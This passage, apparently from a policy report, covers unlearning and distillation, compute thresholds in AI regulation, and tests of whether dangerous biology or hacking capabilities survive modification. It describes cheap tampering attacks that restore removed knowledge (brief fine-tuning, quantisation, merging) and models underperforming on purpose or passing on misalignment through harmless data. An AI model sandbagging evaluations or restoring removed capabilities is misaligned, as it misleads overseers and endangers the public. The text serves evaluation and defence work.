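Lee and colleagues blame the weaker result on too little training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015 per cent of the 2 trillion used to pretrain Gemma-2-2B. In the smaller experiments, repairing a model with *α* at 0.6 took about 35 per cent of the pretraining data for language and 20 per cent for arithmetic. The same shares of Gemma-2-2B's pretraining data would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what they used.

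Their results with heavier damage support this explanation. Gemma-2-2B originally scored 55 per cent on MMLU. After damage and retraining, it scored 49 per cent with *α* at 0.25, 37 per cent at 0.35 and 25 per cent at 0.6, which is no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues expect a company with the original pretraining data and more computing power to avoid the problem.

But lack of training may not be the only reason. Biology is much more closely tied to knowledge worth keeping than Korean is to English, so further training might not separate the biology from that knowledge. To find out, someone would have to repeat the Gemma test with heavier damage and hundreds of billions of training tokens.

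### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The case for distilling from an unlearned teacher depends on the assumption that knowledge the teacher doesn't display can't reach the student. Subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from outputs that seem unrelated to it, casts some doubt on this assumption.

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes chooses cats, although its training data never mentioned them.

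Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that if the teacher and student began as the same model, training the student to imitate the teacher on almost any data tends to move its weights towards the teacher's, and so to pass on the teacher's other traits. This would be reassuring for unlearn-and-distil, where the student starts from random weights. It is more worrying for UNDO, especially when *α* is small, because the student starts as a damaged copy of its teacher, and repairing the copy might also restore some of the hidden knowledge. Lee and colleagues' relearning tests would detect some of the restored knowledge, but they don't isolate the cause.

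Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the teacher and student need a common origin. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained OLMo and Qwen models on each other's number sequences and found no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers. A Qwen student of an OLMo teacher that preferred tigers chose tigers 2.6 per cent of the time, compared with 8.4 per cent for the original Qwen model.

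By contrast, *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a trait passed from a Pythia model to an independently trained model with different data, architecture and size. The two models shared only a tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, yet the trait passed as strongly as it did between models with the same starting weights. The paper suggests this happens because models trained on similar text learn to represent tokens similarly. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, training data, size and architecture separately, and concluded that teacher and student need not share any of them.

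The type of trait and the amount of data may explain some of the disagreement. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers instructed a Qwen teacher to adopt a false identity, excluded every version of the name from the training data and trained a Gemma student on the rest. The student ranked the teacher's false identity first for all five identities they tried. When the teacher posed as GPT, a Gemma student trained on 100,000 examples ranked GPT first. Preferences for animals and plants passed less strongly between the two model families, but the effect grew with the amount of data.

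Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It appeared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, but disappeared when training could adjust all the weights. One Qwen model chose wolves 8.9 per cent of the time before subliminal training. Afterwards, it chose them 50.4 per cent of the time with a LoRA rank of 32 (the rank sets the size of the addition), but only 10.3 per cent with a rank of 512. Removing the standing instruction that the student had seen during training cut the rank-32 figure to 12.9 per cent. If this result holds generally, unlearn-and-distil should be largely unaffected because it trains all the weights.

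These experiments also transfer traits that contain very little information. A student that comes to prefer wolves already knows what a wolf is, so training only has to make it favour the word. Producing a pathogen requires many specific facts, and a randomly initialised student starts with none of them. Subliminal learning is therefore weak evidence that such a student would inherit dangerous knowledge from an unlearned teacher.

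A student that already has dangerous knowledge but has learned not to use it is more concerning. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* warns that a misaligned teacher could pass on misalignment even if the distillation data contains no misaligned outputs. Similarly, a teacher willing to help with weapons might weaken a student's refusals through harmless text, and filtering that text for dangerous words would not prevent this.

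### What an exit criterion would have to record

The student's starting weights are the most important part of the record. A student that starts with dangerous knowledge can keep it while learning to imitate a teacher that lacks it, as the oracle-matching experiment showed. A procedure in *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) has this risk because it trains Zephyr-7B-beta, an existing open-weight model, to imitate a filtered Deep Ignorance model on WMDP's biology material. The planned test of whether the forgetting lasts is to fine-tune the student on mathematics problems. This could expose knowledge that returns by accident, but a deliberate attacker would train on biology.

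A developer who claims that a model started from random weights should record the seed, the number used to generate those weights. An auditor could then re-create them and repeat the first few training steps to check the claim. For UNDO, the record should include the parent model, *α*, *β* and the number of tokens used in distillation, since damaging the weights achieves little without enough training afterwards.

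The record also has to identify every teacher and give its scores on the wanted and unwanted material before and after unlearning. It has to include the teacher's instructions as well as its weights, because in the subliminal learning experiments the same weights passed on different traits under different instructions. If the teacher was itself a student, the developer should trace the chain back, since a capability could come from an unrestricted model two steps earlier. This history helps testers decide what to look for, whatever the distilled model's legal status.

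A developer should keep the prompts and outputs used for distillation, and record whether the student learned from the teacher's written answers or from its full probabilities, which reveal more about the teacher. The developer should also record the number of examples, because a trait that is undetectable after 10,000 may become obvious after 100,000. A search that finds no forbidden terms in the data should count for little, because the Gemma students acquired identities whose names never appeared in their training data.

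The developer should record the student's size, mainly because it shows how far they are extrapolating from published tests. Lee and colleagues tested distillation from random weights only on models with 100 million and 300 million parameters, and their 2-billion-parameter test damaged the weights only lightly and used little data. In their main experiments the student was the same size as its teacher, so those experiments didn't cover the usual commercial case of a large teacher and a much smaller student. Subliminal learning has somewhat broader support, since Cloud and colleagues found it in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but Nief and colleagues point out that OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

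A developer could reduce this uncertainty by running unlearn-and-distil at several model sizes, with a filtered baseline and the same attack budget at each. Training models of 1, 3 and 10 billion parameters would cost far less than training a leading model and would show whether the robustness score rises or falls with size. If the score fell as size increased, the developer would have good reason to keep a larger distilled model under security controls, even if the small ones had resisted attacks well.

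## How much modification makes a different model

A developer could also argue that modification has turned restricted weights into a different model, which the old restrictions no longer cover. Several lawmakers use the computation spent on a modification to judge whether it has produced a different model. They apply this test to decide when a derivative model comes under regulation, or which company is then responsible for it. None of the rules discussed below lifts restrictions on a derivative of a restricted model because of the computation spent modifying it.

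### Private derivatives of published models

ECCN 4E091, the US export control on closed weights that Commerce rescinded in November 2026, had the most detailed rule for derivatives. The Bureau of Industry and Security recognised that people who download open-weight models often need to fine-tune them, and did not want a little extra training to bring such a model under control. A derivative of a published model therefore stayed free unless the added training exceeded

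*D* = max(2.5 × 10²⁵, *N* / 4)

operations, where *N* is the figure behind the entry's floating threshold: the operations needed to match the best published model using the most efficient published methods.

If *N* is 4 × 10²⁵, a quarter of it is 10²⁵, so the fixed figure applies and the limit is 2.5 × 10²⁵. If *N* is 2 × 10²⁶, a quarter of it is 5 × 10²⁵, which becomes the limit. The two figures are equal when *N* is 10²⁶. In January 2025 the bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶, so the fixed figure would almost certainly have applied.

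Even specialists could misread this rule. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) describes the 25 per cent as a share of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. The official entry instead uses *N*, which may be much smaller. If a developer used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that others could match with 8 × 10²⁵, the limit would be 2.5 × 10²⁵, half what the article's wording implies. The bureau also contradicted itself, giving the fixed figure as 2 × 10²⁵ in its introduction to the rule and 2.5 × 10²⁵ in the entry.

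The entry controlled a derivative that exceeded *D* only if its total training, original and added, came to at least 10²⁶ operations. If the parent took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a company could add almost 6 × 10²⁵, well over the nominal limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵, before it needed a licence. A derivative whose total was below *N* was also exempt. In practice, the rule would have affected companies that put a very large amount of private training into one of the best open-weight models.

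A company that crossed the limit could escape control by publishing the resulting model, since the entry never applied to published weights. Publication also restarted the count. Four companies could each add 2 × 10²⁵ operations to the previous company's published model, and the last model would be uncontrolled despite 8 × 10²⁵ operations of added training. Restarting the count made sense if the aim was to control only what outsiders could not already get, but it meant the count did not measure how much a model differed from the original.

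The export rules now have no such test for derivatives, but the old limits could still matter for past exports. Before the rescission, the law firm Pillsbury advised companies to assess their exposure even though the government had said in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, because the statute of limitations is five years.

### Derivatives of restricted models

The allowance for added training applied only to derivatives of published models. Modifying a closed model could not end control, because the total number of operations can only rise. Suppose a developer spends 3 × 10²⁶ operations training a model and another 3 × 10²² unlearning its knowledge of pathogens. The total is 3.0003 × 10²⁶, so by this measure the safer version is slightly more powerful than the original. The modified model could leave control only if *N* rose above its total or someone published its weights.

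AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, a copy of the regulation in a database of AI policy documents, includes a note on closed models trained abroad on chips subject to US controls. Under the note, such a model stayed in that category after fine-tuning, quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory) or other changes. Otherwise a company could have trained a model on those chips, fine-tuned it briefly on other hardware and claimed that the result was a new, uncontrolled product.

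A government can also restrict a model by name. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A second letter exempted certain trusted partners, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. Naming a model avoids disputes over how many operations went into it. But whether a derivative is covered then depends on the wording of the letter, and the government did not publish this one. A company that licensed a fine-tuned version of a named model could not tell from public documents whether the restriction covered that version.

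### Who is responsible for the modified model

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a business that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider, with legal duties of its own, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the cutoff is 10²⁵. If the business cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

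A business whose modification crosses the one-third line becomes a provider, and the original provider keeps its duties for the original model. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the systemic-risk duties, which include securing the weights. A business that stays below the line does not become a provider in this way, even if its modification restores a dangerous capability.

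The guidelines are less helpful to a developer that modifies its own model, because they treat any development it does after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A company that uses unlearning to remove a capability therefore still has the same model for legal purposes, however much computation the unlearning takes. It can argue that the risk has fallen, but it can't avoid having to do so by calling the result a new model.

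California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have set a fixed threshold for when a modified model counts as new. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below that threshold, the result would have been a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent it from causing catastrophic harm. Open-weight developers objected that they couldn't control how other people fine-tuned their models.

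SB 53, the narrower law California passed in 2025, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it, as well as the original training. A company becomes a "frontier developer" only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computation itself, so a small firm that fine-tunes a huge model does not take on the law's duties. As with the export entry, a developer cannot bring its own model below the threshold by training it further.

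### Distilled models in law

Distillation is hard to classify under any of these rules, because a student model can start from random weights and take little computation to train, yet learn a great deal from a restricted teacher. The law could treat the student as a new model or as a continuation of its teacher.

The export entry often treated a distilled model as a continuation of its teacher. If the student relied heavily enough on unpublished data from a closed teacher, its total training operations included the teacher's. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted all checkpoints and fine-tuned versions of one teacher as a single model, so a company could not stay under the limit by dividing the training work among them. If one model helped to train two others, and both of those helped to train a fourth, the first model's operations counted only once towards the fourth's total.

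The adjustment applied only when the teacher's outputs were unpublished. A developer could apparently have excluded the teacher from the student's total by publishing the distillation data before training, even though publication would not have changed what the student learned.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, relied on cost instead. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its computation cost more than $5 million, compared with $100 million for other models. The bill defined distillation as using a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer that had removed a dangerous capability before distillation might therefore claim that the smaller model's capabilities were no longer similar, but the bill did not specify which capabilities to compare or how.

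That clause comes from the 2025 bill, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to bring it closer to California's SB 53, so a developer should not rely on the original wording. SB 53 has no distillation clause, so a student model trained with only 10²⁴ operations would fall below its threshold even if the teacher was far above it.

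The rules therefore have quite different functions:

| Rule | What it counts | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091 (rescinded) | Training added to a published model | When a private derivative needs an export licence |
| European Commission guidelines | Added training as a share of the original | When the modifier becomes a provider |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Operations and cost of fine-tuning | Whether the original developer or the fine-tuner is responsible |
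| RAISE Act (June 2025 text) | Cost of the distilled model | When a student becomes a frontier model |
| SB 53 | Original and later training combined | Which models and developers the law covers |

The European one-third figure is used to identify an additional company that has duties. It does not measure whether the model has become safer, so a developer would be misusing it by citing it as proof that its modified model is free of security controls.

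### Small changes with large effects

A skill can return after far less training than any of these thresholds. The export rule explained how to count operations for a simple network: about six for each weight and each item of training data. For *P* weights and *T* tokens, the total is

*C* = 6 × *P* × *T*.

Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/60,000 of the 2.5 × 10²⁵ limit. To reach the limit, a company would need to train the model on about 60 trillion tokens, four times the roughly 15 trillion that Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.

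Restoring a hidden capability can take much less computation. In the experiment with RMU described earlier, ten unrelated examples were enough to bring back most of the suppressed knowledge. If each example contained 500 tokens and the attacker went through them 100 times, retraining a model with 7 billion weights would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than a billionth of the export limit.

Counting operations also leaves out the work of choosing training data. The export entry excluded the collection and curation of that data, although O'Brien and colleagues expected suitable data to be a bigger obstacle for attackers than computation. If a specialist spent two years assembling a small collection of laboratory protocols and an afternoon training a model on it, only the afternoon's training would count.

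Extensive further training can overwrite a model's old knowledge, but whether it does depends on the data and the training method. A company could train a model on trillions of tokens to improve its programming and leave its knowledge of biological viruses largely intact, because learning the new data doesn't require forgetting it. If the new data included biology textbooks, the model might become more dangerous.

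### Quantisation, pruning and merging

Some procedures change most of a model's weights with little or no training. People use them because they preserve the original model's abilities, even though changing so many weights might seem to dilute what it contained.

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. A 4-bit format has only 16, so nearly every stored number changes. Rounding can also undo unlearning. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both round to 0.5, so the quantised weight is the same as it would have been without unlearning.

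When compression rounds weights to permitted values spaced *s* apart, a small change *δ* from unlearning has roughly a *δ* / *s* chance of altering the rounded weight. If unlearning typically moves weights by 0.002 and the spacing is 0.1, about 98 per cent of them round to the same value as before. The compressed unlearned model is then almost identical to the compressed original.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that quantisation can restore knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. The study tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, with news articles and books as the material to forget. The models retained an average of 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent after 4-bit quantisation. Rounding to 8 bits, which leaves much smaller gaps between possible weight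 values, had little effect. The experiment did not involve weapons knowledge, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject. Rounding is most likely to undo the methods that change a model least and so keep it most useful.

A developer could respond by making larger changes to the weights during unlearning, though this might harm the model's other abilities. Either way, it should test compressed versions of the model, because people who download a large model often quantise it to fit their hardware, and some could unintentionally restore the removed knowledge.

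Pruning sets weights to zero, usually those that contribute least to the model's output. In *SparseGPT* (2023), Frantar and Alistarh removed 60 per cent of the weights from models with about 175 billion parameters, with a negligible loss of accuracy in predicting text. The number of altered weights can therefore greatly overstate how much of a model's ability has been lost. Pruning may damage some rare facts. A developer could also aim it at a dangerous subject, but it would then be a form of unlearning and need the same evidence.

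Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging models that share a parent. If *m* is the share taken from the second model, each new weight is

merged weight = (1 − *m*) × first weight + *m* × second weight.

Suppose a developer merges an unlearned model with a version of the same parent that was trained for programming but never unlearned. A weight that unlearning moved from 0.50 to 0.54 might be 0.49 in the programming version, so averaging the two gives 0.515, much closer to the original. The merge could bring back some of the removed knowledge, even though the developer only wanted better programming. Merging needs no training, so a rule that measures modification by training operations would count it as zero modification.

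Adding random noise can destroy more of a model, but the controlled noise in UNDO was useful only when followed by enough distillation. The proportion of weights changed and the average distance between old and new weights are no better measures of what a model has lost than the amount of computation used to modify it.

### The case for counting computation

Compute rules have practical advantages over capability tests. Developers usually set a computing budget before training starts, so a company can work out whether a planned modification will exceed a threshold. An auditor can check the result against hardware records and the formula for *C*, without handling dangerous material or deciding which questions a model should fail. Experts should be able to agree on whether a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, even if they disagree about whether it could help someone make a weapon.

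The number of derivatives is another reason to set a high compute threshold. According to *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Alibaba's Qwen family alone is the base of roughly 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face. No regulator could test every derivative for dangerous biological capabilities. A high threshold exempts nearly all the developers of these models, including a hospital or translation company that fine-tunes a model for its own use, and lets regulators focus on the few companies able to change a leading model substantially.

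Newsom gave the main objection when he vetoed SB 1047, arguing that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. His objection is weaker against a rule that only assigns responsibility for a modified model. Someone has to be responsible, and a company that has spent tens of millions of dollars retraining the model is a reasonable choice, whether or not the model has become more dangerous.

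The same count would be much less suitable as a criterion for leaving security controls, because developers choose how much computation to use. If a third of the original computation were enough to lift the controls on a model, a company could qualify by training it on more of the same data. That would be expensive, and the resulting model would probably be better at everything, including whatever had made it worth guarding.

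## Tests of whether a capability is gone

To find out whether a capability has survived a modification, testers have to try to bring it back, because counting training operations cannot show this. They take the role of an attacker who has the weights, retrain or otherwise alter the model, and measure what it can then do. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it published its gpt-oss models. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported attacking it by fine-tuning before release.

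OpenAI's test was meant to find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become, not whether an attempt to remove a capability had worked. A test of removal can use most of the same design, but it must also show whether the modification made it harder for an attacker to restore the capability.

### The capability and the attacker

A claim that a model has lost its capability in "biology" is too broad to test. A testable claim specifies a task and a level of success, such as finding the fault in a failed laboratory procedure as often as an experienced scientist would. Capabilities can return gradually, so after minutes of retraining a model may recite facts about a virus but still be unable to explain why an experiment went wrong. Testers should set the level before they start so that the developer can't later choose one that the model happened to miss.

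The attacker that testers need to imitate depends on what the developer wants to do with the weights. A test on a hobbyist's budget would not justify moving them from SL4 to SL3, because intelligence agencies can afford far more retraining. For open release, testers have to imitate the strongest attacker who would gain anything from the weights.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI considered an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. It assumed that the attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This assumption is sensible because an attacker who could would have little need for gpt-oss.

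### The attack budget

Researchers measure attacks in tokens, training steps, computation or effort, which makes their results hard to compare. A step may process eight examples or eight thousand. Money is a better common unit for an exit criterion, provided the figure includes the whole project. If an attacker spends *D* on data and skilled labour and *k* on each training run, and a run succeeds with probability *q*, the expected cost is

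*C* = *D* + *k* / *q*.

Suppose a specialist's time costs $30,000, each run costs $500 and one run in 20 works. The expected cost of a success is $40,000, but a tester who reported only the successful run would put it at $500. Computation can also be a small part of the total, as in the main attack on the Deep Ignorance models, where the data had cost far more to produce.

Testers with a fixed budget also need to decide how hard to search. Casper and colleagues observe that researchers often report defences that withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other people attack those defences, the best last only several hundred steps. The inventors may overstate robustness unintentionally, because they know which attacks their method anticipates, while an outsider is more likely to try something else.

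### Several attacks and the worst result

Testers should try several kinds of attack, since an attacker needs only one that works. Most research has concentrated on fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues list pruning, merging, quantisation, distillation and manipulation of activations among the other ways to weaken a model's safeguards. They found no research that had tested tamper-resistant training against deliberate attacks of these other kinds. The choice of fine-tuning data also greatly affects the result, so testers learn much more from ten runs on different documents than from ten runs on the same ones.

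If *S*(*a*) is the model's score after attack *a*, the figure to report is

*W* = max *S*(*a*)

over all the attacks within the budget. An average would be misleading. If nine attacks fail and the tenth restores the capability, whoever downloads the weights can use the tenth.

Luck also inflates the highest score. A model that guesses the answers to 100 four-option questions should score 25 per cent, with a random error of about four points. If testers try 40 attacks that have no effect, the highest score will typically be around 34 per cent. They can correct for this by repeating the most successful attack and testing the resulting model on new questions.

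No team can try every attack, so it matters how well the attacks it tries predict the success of others. Che, Casper and colleagues studied this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), using versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from which various methods had supposedly removed hazardous knowledge. They tried five attacks that changed only the model's input and six that altered its weights or activations. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo state-of-the-art unlearning.

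Che and colleagues also found that a model's resistance to one attack was related to its resistance to others, and that a few underlying factors explained much of the variation. The success of tampering attacks predicted, and tended to overestimate, the success of held-out input attacks. For a model that stays on its developer's servers, fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might extract.

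The prediction is less useful for weights that will leave those servers, because tampering is then the threat itself. Casper and colleagues warn that safeguards that withstand one kind of tampering can fail against another. A correlation found among versions of a single small model also may not hold for a defence built on a different principle.

### Two comparisons

Evaluators need to compare the worst score, or the successful attack that takes the fewest resources, with results from two other models. They can use a model trained on filtered data to measure how hard it is to teach the capability to a model that never had it. Testing the best open-weight model shows what an attacker can already do without the new weights.

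A developer that compares an unlearned model only with a baseline trained on filtered data could mistake a successful removal for a safe release. Suppose restoring the capability after unlearning costs $900 and teaching it to the baseline costs $1,000. Unlearning has worked almost as well as filtering the data, but neither model offers much protection if anyone can add the capability for $1,000 or less. If bringing the best open model to the same level costs $20,000, publishing either model would make the capability much cheaper for an attacker to obtain.

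The second comparison alone can hide a failed removal. If an open model already has the capability, restoring it in the unlearned weights for $50 adds little danger. But it also shows that the removal method does not work, so the developer should not rely on that method for its next model, which may have no publicly available equivalent.

Testers have to attack all three models equally hard. This is expensive, so they may have to settle for a smaller filtered baseline, as with UNDO's robustness score.

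### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI attacked a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. It first used reinforcement learning to reward answers that complied with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero and, with slight tuning, left general ability intact. OpenAI then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It left out AI self-improvement because it judged that gpt-oss was far from the High threshold and that a little more training was unlikely to change that.

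| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training | Web browsing, specialist biology questions, laboratory procedures with deliberate errors | 264 hacking exercises with a terminal and a web browser |
| Tests | Questions on creating biological threats, laboratory troubleshooting | Professional-level exercises kept out of training, five simulated networks |
| Effect | Substantial gains on many tests | A slight gain, within the margin of error |
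| Comparison with o3 | One point better on one of the four main tests, worse on the others | About three points worse on the exercises; neither model broke into a simulated network unaided |

OpenAI compared the results with its closed model o3, which it had judged below the High threshold in both domains. For biology, it used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. It also compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model in biology, though often by a small margin. When gpt-oss had neither the extra training nor a browser, at least one of the other open-weight models matched or nearly matched it on most of the tests.

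OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them. For a release decision, this error favors caution because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Comparing the cost of restoring a modified model with the cost of adapting a public one can err in the other direction. If testers search harder for the cheapest way to adapt the public model than for the cheapest way to restore the modified one, they will underestimate the risk of publishing the modified model.

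OpenAI found that most of the failures behind the weak cybersecurity result came from general faults, such as mismanaging time, struggling with tools and giving up on promising approaches. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse the web in 74 per cent of attempts. Training on hacking exercises did little to fix these faults, and a model without them might gain much more from the same exercises.

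When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it filtered several biology-related datasets to roughly half their size, but the model did as well in biology as its general ability would predict. OpenAI concluded that filtering had brought no easy gains, and added that an attacker might not gain much either by training the model on more biology. It did not test the second claim by restoring the filtered documents, and it lists further pretraining of that kind among the ways an attacker might do better than its own team.

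METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method for OpenAI before release, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). They saw an early draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the study team. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It added training data on faulty laboratory procedures, wrote a new test that could not have leaked onto the internet and tried stronger supporting software for the model.

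SecureBio also ran its own biology tests. On average across four of them, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio still judged o3 more reliable and thorough overall. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold in either domain, even after hostile fine-tuning, and OpenAI published the weights.

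This is a better basis for release than the refusal rates that other developers were reporting. But OpenAI chose the attacker, carried out the training and decided which criticisms to accept. Its conclusion was also easier to reach in cybersecurity, because every model it tried was far from the threshold. A model that began above the threshold and fell just below it after unlearning would need more precise estimates, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of its tests had margins of error of several points.

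### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

In August 2026, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from the larger Muse Spark. Once compressed, it is small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. According to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta assessed the model under its own safety framework before release.

According to the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta rated Glimmer's risk as moderate or lower in chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Meta tested Glimmer for the chemistry and biology rating and inferred the other two from Muse Spark 1.0, a stronger model with the same ratings. Meta's framework did not strictly require the assessment, because Glimmer was generally less capable than Muse Spark, but Meta carried it out "as a matter of prudence".

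| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% |
| Human pathogens | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| WMDP biology | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| WMDP chemistry | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| Laboratory protocols | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

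Meta concluded that Glimmer was roughly in line with open models of its size and weaker than larger ones, and so unlikely to enable new threats. The scores support this for the model as published. Kimi K3 beats it on all six tests, but K3 is much larger, so someone with a single graphics card would have to choose among the other three models. Glimmer beats those three on two of the tests.

The model card describes no attempt to fine-tune Glimmer for harm, and it refers readers to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* for its assessment methods. Meta also tested Glimmer against obstacles that would stop real attackers, and again rated the risk as moderate or lower. But the ratings for cybersecurity and loss of control depend on the assumption that a weaker model will remain weaker after an attacker trains it. This may well be true, given how little hostile training improved gpt-oss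 at hacking, but a general ranking of two models does not establish it.

After Glimmer, Meta released a much larger model, publishing the weights of the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) recommends it for programming and multi-step work. According to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), Meta gave the model extra safety training to suit it to use outside the company's controls.

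Extra safety training changes how a model responds when first downloaded, but it is not evidence that a capability is missing. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced that software for fine-tuning the model and training it by reinforcement learning was available on the day of release, so users could retrain it immediately. The useful evidence for a release like this would be the model's scores after a capable team had used that software to make it as dangerous as possible.

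### Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

A model can fail a test because the testers did not draw out its full ability. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the published version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and improved the model's ability in biology, it beat the experts' score of about 20 per cent.

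Testers can easily spot refusals, but poor technique on their own part is harder to notice because the model appears to be performing as well as it can. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning worked better than imitation of successful examples for hacking exercises, and that taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not help in biology. It could not have known either result in advance. Its model card describes the hacking scores as likely lower bounds because better supporting software could raise them substantially.

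Test results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. OpenAI counted an exercise as solved if the model succeeded in any of 12 tries. It extrapolated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries to solve three quarters of the professional exercises. An attacker searching published code for flaws on a private machine could make that many tries, but one working on a live network would probably attract attention long before the last. The same model could therefore pass a test that allows only as many tries as a live network would, but fail one that allows hundreds.

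Deliberate underperformance is a more serious problem. A developer could train a model to give wrong answers to questions that resemble a test, or a model could learn to do this without anyone intending it. Its score would then resemble that of a model that had lost the capability, and asking more questions of the same kind would reinforce the mistaken conclusion that the capability was gone.

Fine-tuning a model on correct answers offers some protection against it failing on purpose. If the answers are still in the model, its score should jump after a few examples, well before it could have learned them from the training data. Testers can look for that jump by training on one group of facts and testing on another, as Deeb and Roger did. A filtered baseline should show no jump.

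Reinforcement learning can reward only answers the model produces. If the model never produces a correct one, testers need to supply worked examples from an expert or another model. A low score after reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't show whether the capability is gone. Testers also need access to the weights, because outsiders who can only query the model lack the best tool for detecting underperformance.

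### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark and to repeat after each attack, but they can exaggerate or hide differences in practical ability. For example, all the models compared in OpenAI's model card beat a strong expert score of 63 per cent on multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge. On a new test of similar knowledge, which required short written answers about procedures that were not online, they all fell below a strong expert score of 36.4 per cent.

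The reversal shows that a developer could reach opposite conclusions about whether a model matches experts, depending on which test it used. The two tests differ in more than their format, so it is unclear how much of the reversal is due to multiple choice.

WMDP also cannot separate good models well, because most of them score close to the top. In Meta's figures, Muse Glimmer is only 2.6 points behind Kimi K3 on WMDP's biology questions but 17.4 points behind on molecular biology. Unlearning can still lower WMDP scores a lot, so the test is a convenient first check. But once an attack has brought the score back to the high eighties, the test is little further help in measuring how much practical ability has returned.

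Open-ended tests cost more than multiple-choice ones. For its new troubleshooting test, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write up procedures they had used, kept 52 of those procedures, and had 12 experts take the test for comparison. A developer could use multiple-choice questions to find the most promising attacks and run the open-ended test only after those.

### Tools and data that arrive later

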